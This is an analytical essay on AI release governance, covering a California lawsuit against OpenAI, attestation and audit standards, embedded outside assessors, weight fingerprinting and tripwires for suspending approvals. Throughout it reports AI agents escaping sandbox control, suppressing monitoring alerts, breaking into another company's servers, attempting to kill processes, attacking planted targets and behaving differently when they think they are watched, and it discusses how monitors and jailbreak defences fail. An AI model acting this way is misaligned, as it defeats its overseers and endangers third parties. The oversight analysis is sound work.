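The state also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint alleges that agents escaped the company's control more than 80 times during tests, citing the company's own admission. IBTimes UK notes that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites an October OpenAI report, which found that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also pointed to the company's detailed technical and independent reports, as evidence that it had responded openly. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

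Saying little has not protected OpenAI either. The California attorney general served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and it treats that thin response as a further sign of wrongdoing. Other states have also pressed the company for more information about the incident (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

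The dispute is partly about what OpenAI could have foreseen. In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has called it a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A decision record from before the tests would be strong evidence for OpenAI if it showed that a named person had considered an escape, had good grounds to expect the sandbox to hold and had set conditions for stopping. It would be equally strong evidence for the state if it showed that executives knew the sandbox was weak and put the launch date first.

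The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer. The state also wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from misconduct.

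Florida's case over ChatGPT is different, but it also depends on what the company knew. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI and Sam Altman ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. A court may reject the claims in either state, but both suits suggest that a company is most exposed when its records contradict its public statements or its conduct. Writing less down would remove some of the evidence of a contradiction, but to remove the contradiction itself, a company has to promise only what it actually does and act on the warnings it receives.

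### A model record

The record below continues the example of the 40 security researchers. Their trial has ended, and the developer has to decide who may use the model next. The company, people and figures are invented. The record fits on about a page because the evidence stays in the safety case. The objector wrote the dissent herself, and the chief executive had to answer it.

| Entry | Decision record, 28 May |
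|---|---|
| Decision | Give 300 security firms access to model K4, version 4.2, for 30 days from 2 June. |
| Purpose | Help defenders to repair software before attackers have a similar model. |
| Decision-maker | Anna Moreau, chief executive. She accepts the residual risk. The board's safety committee read the draft on 20 May and did not use its veto. |
| Grounds | Safety case 3.1 puts the chance of serious damage at 0.4 per cent. The company set its limit of 1 per cent in January, before testing. Moreau read the full test results for version 4.2. |
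| Rejected: public release | Nobody has shown that the filter can withstand determined strangers. |
| Rejected: another trial with 40 researchers | The risk would be lower, at about 0.1 per cent, but 40 people could repair too little software. |
| Rejected: 300 firms for 90 days | This was the original proposal. Moreau shortened it after the dissent below. |
| Dissent | Ruth Osei, head of safety: "We attacked the filter for two weeks. A patient criminal would spend three months. I would wait." |
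| Answer | Moreau: "Two weeks is too short to support 90 days of access. We will allow 30 days and keep attacking the filter throughout. I accept the risk in the meantime." |
| Conditions before access opens | Every firm has signed the contract and received its security keys. Osei has confirmed that monitoring works on version 4.2. |
| Stop if | A firm loses a key, monitoring fails for an hour, or anyone gets a working attack past the filter. The engineer on duty can stop access without asking. |
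| Forecasts | Between two and six false alarms per 1,000 requests. An 80 per cent chance that nobody defeats the filter in 30 days. |
| What Moreau does not grasp | How the filter works inside. The decision depends only on how often it fails. |
| | Whether two weeks of attacks predict the next 30 days. The decision depends on this. She relies on the lead tester, who correctly predicted how long the previous filter would last. |
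| Unease | All three outside testers used similar methods, so they may have missed the same weakness. |
| End of approval | 2 July. Any further access needs a new record. |
| Signed | Anna Moreau, 28 May, 16:10. Ruth Osei confirms that her dissent is complete. |

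## Attestation by officers and outside assessors

Anna Moreau's signature shows who accepted the risk of releasing K4, but it gives the 300 security firms little reason to believe her record, because they cannot see the test results and she wants the release to go ahead. An attestation is a signed statement, by an officer or an independent party, that a specified claim holds under specified criteria. How much it helps the firms depends on the claim. An outsider can confirm that a company copied its test scores correctly into a report, but nobody can yet confirm in the same sense that a model is safe.

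### What makes an attestation possible

Accountants have a general standard for attesting to matters other than past accounts, such as a factory's carbon emissions. It is called ISAE 3000, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued the current version in 2013. Under ISAE 3000, an engagement needs:

- a responsible party, who answers for the matter in question (here, the AI developer)
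- a practitioner, who is independent of the developer, examines the matter and signs a written report
- intended users, such as customers or a regulator, who will rely on the report
- a defined subject, such as one version of a model or one approval
- suitable criteria against which to measure the subject
- sufficient evidence for the conclusion

Criteria are suitable if they are relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Reliable criteria lead different practitioners to similar results from the same facts. A company may write its own criteria, but the practitioner has to judge whether they are suitable, and the users of the report have to be able to read them. The developer may be a user, but not the only one, so a report written purely for its own engineers is advice rather than assurance.

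The practitioner can check the developer's measurement or make a new one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction for AI. What it calls a confirmatory assessment examines how the developer carried out its own assessments and whether the evidence supports their conclusions, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. A confirmatory assessment takes less work, but the assessor will probably also miss any danger that the developer's tests could not detect.

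Practitioners also offer different amounts of assurance. Agreed procedures, which fall under a separate standard, offer none:

| Engagement | What the practitioner does | What the report concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely | The claim is correct in all material respects |
| Limited assurance | Less work, with a greater chance of missing an error | Nothing came to light to suggest that the claim is wrong |
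| Agreed procedures | Only the steps agreed with the client | A list of findings, with no overall conclusion |

If a developer claims that its monitoring ran throughout June, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance might compare the monitoring logs with every server's records. One giving limited assurance might question the engineers and look for odd gaps in a chart. One following agreed procedures might check five named days and report that monitoring ran on all five. A hurried customer could misread that last report as confirming the whole month, though it covers only the five days checked.

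### Three statements put to the test

A developer might want an outsider to sign a statement that the test results are reported accurately, that the company followed its framework in approving the model, or that the model is safe to release.

To check the accuracy of the test result for the model that solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks, a practitioner would compare the score with the logs, confirm which version the testers used, and rerun some of the tasks. Her criteria have to cover omissions as well as mistakes. If the model has a 12 per cent chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve about 72 of the 100 with ten attempts at each. Both scores are accurate, so the testers must report how many attempts the model had, along with any runs they threw away. With criteria like these and access to the logs, a practitioner could give reasonable assurance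 on the results today, although the test itself might still be too easy.

It is harder to attest that the company followed its framework. The framework supplies the criteria, but the practitioner first has to know which framework applies. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework, and it designates the second as its framework under California law. Companies revise these documents, so the statement also has to name the version in force on the day of approval.

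The practitioner can check whether staff finished the required reports before the decision, whether the right people approved it, and whether the promised safeguards were running when access opened. She cannot check a requirement to "sufficiently minimise" a risk in the same way, because two competent practitioners could read the same file and disagree. A rule that the board committee "may" review a decision also gives her nothing to check, because the company cannot breach it. An honest attestation would therefore list the requirements it covers and leave out those she cannot check. A developer that wanted a broader attestation would have to write a more precise framework.

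Practitioners have no agreed criteria for judging the statement "This model is safe to release". Moreau's company accepted a 1 per cent chance of serious damage, and its safety case put the chance at 0.4 per cent. A practitioner who thought the limit should be 0.1 per cent would refuse to sign on the same evidence. Even if everyone accepted the 1 per cent limit, the evidence would still be weak, because the 0.4 per cent estimate came largely from judgement. The tests behind such estimates have no settled method either. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offered the company's lessons as a contribution to standards that were still emerging. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) reported that no standard existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

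Accountants face a similar problem with profit forecasts, since no auditor can confirm next year's profit. Under another international standard, ISAE 3400, the practitioner gives limited assurance that the assumptions are a reasonable basis for the forecast, and an opinion on whether the company prepared the forecast properly from them. An AI assessor could sign a similar statement that she found nothing to make a safety case's assumptions unreasonable, and that its conclusion follows from them. This would be weaker than a promise of safety but still useful to a buyer, especially if the assessor listed the assumptions she was least sure of.

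### Signatures from inside the company

An officer of the company can also attest. The officer is not independent, but knows more than any outside assessor and can be punished for lying. The best-known model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that they have read each quarterly and annual report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate under the Act's criminal provision can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification was wilful.

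An executive who certifies something "to their knowledge" might be tempted to avoid learning about problems. To discourage this, the Act requires officers to certify that they are responsible for procedures that bring material information to them, and that they have evaluated whether those procedures work. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by managers or others with a significant role in those controls.

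These certificates cover periodic reports, so they do not reach a release decision unless the company writes about it there. A developer could adapt the wording for a single release, though. Its chief executive might certify that:

1. she has read the full test results for the version about to go out
2. to her knowledge, the system card contains nothing false and omits nothing that would make it misleading
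3. staff have a working route for bringing failed tests and dissents to her, and she has checked it
4. she has told the board's safety committee about every serious weakness that she knows of

This makes it harder for the officer to say later that nobody told her about a problem, but it doesn't require her to certify that the model is safe. The danger is that she will protect herself by collecting signatures from the managers below her, who will collect them from their own staff, as happened at NASA before the Challenger launch.

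California's Senate Bill 53 bans materially false or misleading statements instead of requiring a signature. The ban covers what frontier developers say about catastrophic risk from their models and how they manage it, and also what large developers say about complying with their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue above which the law counts a developer as large.

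The ban on false claims can apply to a single release, because a false claim in a new model's transparency report could break the law. The ban also gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that writes "the filter blocked 99 per cent of attacks in our tests" risks a penalty if the true figure was 80 per cent, but "we have robust safeguards" is much harder to prove false. The ban works best when another rule requires companies to be specific.

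### Duties that bring in outsiders

California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers design their own risk management and gives public bodies some means of checking developers' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) traces this approach to an earlier California report on frontier AI policy. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework, and its Senate Bill 315 goes further on outside checks by requiring annual audits from 2028.

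An annual audit suits the recurring parts of a developer's work. A random sample could miss the riskiest release, so the auditor has to select that release deliberately. Even then, the audit can come too late, because customers could use a model released in January 2028 for a year before an auditor finished reviewing that year's approvals.

California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence if they were sued over an injury. The scheme could have applied to a single release, since each certificate would have covered a particular model. But the private bodies would have written much of the standard, and a developer could have chosen the most lenient one. Assembly Bill 1405, also from 2025, proposed requiring AI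 auditors to enrol with a state agency and giving the public a way to report their misconduct. These rules would make an auditor's signature more credible but would not specify what the auditor must examine.

Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its own commitment is to independent assessments of its safety controls. A controls audit can be useful, but it has the same limits as a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

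| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Does it reach a single release? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley certificates | Quarterly and annual reports | Only if the report discusses the release |
| SB 53's ban on false statements | Public claims about risk and compliance | Yes, if the company makes a specific claim |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Only if the auditor selects it, and probably afterwards |
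| California SB 813, as introduced | Voluntary certification of models and applications | Yes, if the developer seeks it |
| California AB 1405, as proposed | The conduct of AI auditors | No |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside audit | Not specifically |

One advantage of periodic assessments over assessments of releases is that they can cover models the public never sees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies at intervals, regardless of what they were releasing at the time. It wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

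### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Amodei and Altman both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to internal models, data and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI then bargained over what the assessors could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed sources who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it redacted confidential material but did not seek approval over whole reports.

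OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a post of 16 November, named four assessors. Its protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a way to settle disputes. The agreements differ a good deal, as the details in thezvi's account show:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
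| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's work is the furthest from an attestation because it mainly helps OpenAI improve its models, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. METR has more freedom, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed to a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

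Transluce's task is close to a confirmatory assessment. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The two organisations also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results influence release decisions, so it is the part of the programme most relevant to deployment.

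### The four claims Apollo is testing

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the central question as whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. Apollo will assess four claims in two stages:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these mechanisms.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
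3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

All four could serve as premises in a safety case, and OpenAI says that the assessments complement its safety cases. They are more specific than "this model is safe", but still hard to attest because three of them are claims that something is absent. Suppose OpenAI's staff use a model in a million sessions and it attempts subversion in ten. A random sample of 10,000 sessions has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of the ten. Apollo therefore needs a good way to search for suspicious sessions, and how well the search works depends on the fourth claim. If a model can hide its reasoning, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence for the third claim.

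A finding in the style of limited assurance would suit these claims. It would state that Apollo looked in specified places, by specified methods, and found no subversion. Readers would then need to know where Apollo could not look. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists relevant code, datasets, training results and intermediate versions of models among the things Apollo can examine. Access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk, or if it is valuable intellectual property, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

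The same principle applies to publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions because a finding looks bad. Apollo has the right to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. This right is valuable because readers who know that a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see will at least not assume they can check it themselves.

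### What staff tell the assessors

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can either ask OpenAI to attest to this or look for the gap in the logs itself. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

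This rule is partly ordinary good practice, because an employee may be mistaken and auditors do not rely on conversations alone either. But here OpenAI controls the other evidence. If the logs for that weekend concern a model outside the agreed scope, Apollo has no independent way to confirm what the employee said. Readers then learn what happened only if OpenAI attests to it; otherwise they learn only that the company refused to confirm something. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner also collects written statements from the responsible party, but these support other evidence and cannot replace it.

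OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to freely. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer worried about the launch therefore couldn't discuss it with them in any depth without the company knowing. After the dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn, some engineers may decide against it.

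Access to staff matters as much as access to files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, said that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none. He said auditors mainly need access to people. Employees can tell an assessor which documents to read.

### Less than employee-level access

On 12 September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements provide much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could see the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. thezvi welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but called the access "nothing like employee level". He also noted that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows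 its own safety practices and commitments. As a result, no outside assessor attests that the company followed its framework, although that is the most useful statement about a release decision that an assessor could attest to today.

The dismissed researchers consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were bargaining for small improvements in access, and none of his colleagues could explain why they had to after Altman's pledge. All three researchers are in a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main complaint.

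Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and often approves the members of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article cites the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers warned that these agents had much worse judgement than people. Four months for a team of six is a large improvement on that.

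OpenAI says it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. Its spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These are reasonable points about a pilot, and a company does have secrets valuable to its rivals, but neither explains why Altman promised more two months earlier.

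Apollo's public comments became less favourable. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner should not accept work as an assurance engagement if the client's restrictions would leave her unable to reach any conclusion, unless the law requires her to accept it. That standard does not bind Apollo, and a pilot that exposes its own limits can still be worth doing. But OpenAI could not fairly present an inconclusive report as assurance.

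Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that outside assessors can be given wider access. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own staff who assess risks from its models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's employees as they would with a colleague. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged messages and, usually, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance. METR may say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive.

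In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the idea of seating auditors beside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because people find it hard to criticise their friends. Anthropic wants its assessors to own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially, which helps, but it still chose them. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning and rotating assessors, as bank supervisors can do with their examiners.

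### Whether the tested model is the released one

Even a perfect assessment is of little use to customers if the company then releases a different system. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has pointed out that outsiders cannot confirm that the system a company releases is the one assessors tested. The two can differ even when the developer intends no deception, because its engineers may compress the model to make it cheaper to run, or loosen a filter, after the assessment.

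Cryptography offers a partial remedy. Software can calculate a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, from the file that contains a model's weights. If anyone changes a single number in the file, the hash changes completely. The process could work in four steps:

1. The assessor calculates the hash of the model she tested and publishes it in her report.
2. The developer loads the model onto servers whose chips can measure what they are running.
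3. Each chip signs a statement that contains the hash, using a secret key that the developer cannot read or copy.
4. A customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the report.

The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, but no longer has to take the developer's word. The fingerprint must also cover the filters, the standing instructions and the tools the model can use, because changing any of these can make the same weights more dangerous. The developer can publish hashes without revealing the files. In a simpler version, the chief executive would put the hash in her certificate, so that she signs for one exact system.

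Matching hashes prove only that two systems are identical, and the same system can behave differently for different people. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on whom they believed they were talking to, even when the task stayed the same. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer people from AI laboratories more cautiously. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this was no longer visible in newer models.

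Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being watched. An assessor could do this with records of real use after release, if the developer protected customers' privacy. Steinhardt objected that such samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems. A developer that wants an attestation before release therefore still depends on tests that the model may recognise, and has to compare their results with real use once customers have access.

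## When an approval stops being valid

Comparing test results with real use may show a developer that an approval no longer holds. Its engineers may have retrained the model or connected it to new tools. Customers may be using it in ways nobody tested, or attackers may have published a way around a filter that had worked for months. Approval of a novel system should therefore last only for a limited time, and only while the premises behind it remain true.

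Suppose all four premises of a safety case are true on the day of approval, and each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming false in any month. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four are still true after *t* months is 0.98^(4*t*), which is 92 per cent after one month, 78 per cent after three and 62 per cent after six. A developer that wants to stay at least 90 per cent sure that all four are still true would have to check them again after about 40 days. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the real rate is probably higher just after a launch, when thousands of people start attacking the filters.

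Governments and researchers want developers to plan for approvals that stop being valid. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not ready. METR lists a timetable for retesting models after deployment among the elements it found in safety frameworks.

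### Three ways to end an approval

An approval with an expiry date ends on that day unless somebody renews it. The invented approval of K4, for example, ended on 2 July. An expiry date prompts a review even if nobody has noticed a problem, because anyone who wants to continue must make the case again. But an approval can become unsafe before it expires, even on its second day. People can also renew it out of habit, so a renewal should require new evidence, such as a month of monitoring results.

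A tripwire is an observation that automatically suspends an approval. In K4's case, one was the loss of a security key by any of the 300 firms. The developer chooses tripwires in advance so that the engineer on duty does not have to argue for a suspension. A tripwire resembles the stopping criteria in a nuclear test, but it also withdraws permission to restart. It works only for dangers that somebody anticipated and can observe in time.

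A duty to reassess requires the developer to review an approval after any material change, meaning any change that could make a premise of the safety case false. If a security firm connected K4 to a tool that can install software on its customers' computers, the developer would have to review the approval even though K4 itself had not changed. The duty covers changes that nobody listed beforehand, but it works only if somebody notices the change and admits that it matters.

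Suspending an approval should be easier than restoring it. A junior engineer or a program can suspend it, but only the person who accepted the original risk, or someone more senior, should restore it, and only after seeing a corrected safety case. None of the three devices helps much once a company has published a model's weights. Approval to publish them is therefore effectively permanent and needs stronger evidence from the start.

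### The six-month check

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will reassess the risks of a model subject to the EU's AI Act, and update its Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting those risks "has been materially undermined". OpenAI's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident.

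Even if nothing of this kind happens, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary in three cases:

1. The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
2. OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe or safer under an appendix to the Code.

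The first exception is too broad, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous when attackers find a better way to use it. OpenAI would still have to update the report if it had grounds to believe that the old justification no longer held, but a regular check is meant to find problems that nobody has noticed yet.

The second exception depends on a plan that may change. If a developer skips an update because a successor is three weeks away and then withholds the successor, the old report stays in place even though the reason for skipping the update is gone. The exception should lapse if the new model does not appear within the month. The third exception makes sense for small updates, as long as the evidence about the comparison model is recent.

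Customers can keep using the model while staff update its report, so the six-month check is a duty to reassess rather than an expiry date. OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. These tests could reveal a problem much sooner than six months, but OpenAI decides when to run them.

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI published accounts of several decisions to suspend, restore or withhold an approval, so we can compare these devices with what a developer did under pressure. Nearly everything known about those decisions comes from OpenAI itself.

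### A long-running model returns to work

The earliest decision concerned an internal model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that, during limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that follows the whole task, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result.

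Before restoring limited access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company said the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity. It also said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed.

This is reasonable evidence for a limited return, but it is weaker than it seems. The replays came from failures the engineers had already studied, so they show little about new failures. The company also judged severity itself. One of its low-severity examples was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on the machine. Only a lucky timeout stopped it from running, so judging the attempt by its outcome overstates how well the safeguards worked.

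The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and for its candour. He objected that a developer which keeps patching individual failures without correcting the tendency behind them is "sitting on a time bomb". The objection only partly applies, because OpenAI had worked on the model's alignment as well as on monitoring. But the replay could not show whether the tendency had gone or the monitor had become better at catching it.

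OpenAI wrote that it paused the model because of "incidents", which suggests that more than one occurred before the pause. A better tripwire would have suspended all access at the first confirmed case of the model getting round a restriction. Speed matters because agents act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm (International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*). After access resumed, a second failure of the same kind should have led the company to suspend it again until it had found the cause.

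### Research jobs without a monitor

In July, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused every frontier research job that could execute code or use tools with possible access to the internet, then decided separately whether each could resume.

Reviewing the jobs one by one was good practice, because a single approval for all of them would have hidden the weakest, but the pause came after the harm. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every job that used tools. Eighteen months before the break-in, METR had warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model before release does nothing to catch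 misbehaviour during training or internal use.

A missing monitor is the better tripwire here. If models with tools may run only when a working monitor covers them, staff do not have to guess which jobs are dangerous.

### Astra approaches the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation.

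In this case, a tripwire worked much as intended. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown. The company applied its rule for capabilities it cannot exclude and told the public within a day. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

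However, the tripwire could be triggered only once the test results arrived, and Astra may have had the same abilities for some time under the weaker controls. A lower limit would have left a safety margin. For example, OpenAI could have tested Astra at fixed points during training and moved it into the strictest environment as soon as it clearly outperformed GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier model at the High level. That would have put the stronger controls in place before anyone had to ask whether Astra was Critical.

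### The two-week pause

By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It used that time to strengthen its research environments, run its own attacks on them and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

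The same post describes a new tripwire. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively that the alarm is false within another 30 minutes.

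This rule rightly makes doubt lead to a pause. But it still relies on people to act on the alert, and one of the three teams wants the run to continue. The two periods can also add up to an hour, which is a long time if a capable agent is already attacking another company's servers. For the most serious breaches, it would be safer to pause the job immediately and investigate afterwards.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. It warned that the figure varies a great deal from job to job.

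### The restart on 28 August

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and disclosed this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). It wrote that new safety and security requirements were in place and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The company knew more than in July because it had done smaller-scale work under the stricter controls. The post does not state which result would have kept the run on hold.

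OpenAI published four posts about these decisions between 20 July and 1 September, but did not name any person or committee that suspended or restored an approval, including whoever approved the restart. Someone inside the company may have signed a full decision record, but outsiders cannot tell whether the person who lifted a suspension was also responsible for keeping the run on schedule.

An expiry date would have been particularly useful for this run because, after three weeks of training, the model was no longer the one approved on the first day. OpenAI could have approved only the first few days and made each extension depend on new tests of the latest version and on the monitor still catching planted misbehaviour.

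### A restricted release

On 1 September, in the same post, OpenAI judged that GPT‑6 Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI began rolling out the model within days (Fortune, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

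In OpenAI's published tests of jailbreaks, tricks to get a model to help with something it should refuse, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT‑5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI also uses classifiers, programs that look for misuse, and a successful jailbreak would still have to get past those.

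OpenAI also planted tempting targets around very difficult tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. GPT‑5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. A score of zero is stronger evidence when there are more tests. By the formula used earlier, zero in 20 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent, and zero in 200 with up to 1.5 per cent.

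The restricted release included a tripwire for single tasks, a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. In the API, which lets other companies' software use the model, the task then stops. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may instead be asked to review the action before continuing. This is convenient when the alarm is false, but it lets the person who knows least about the danger, and may be in the greatest hurry, lift the suspension.

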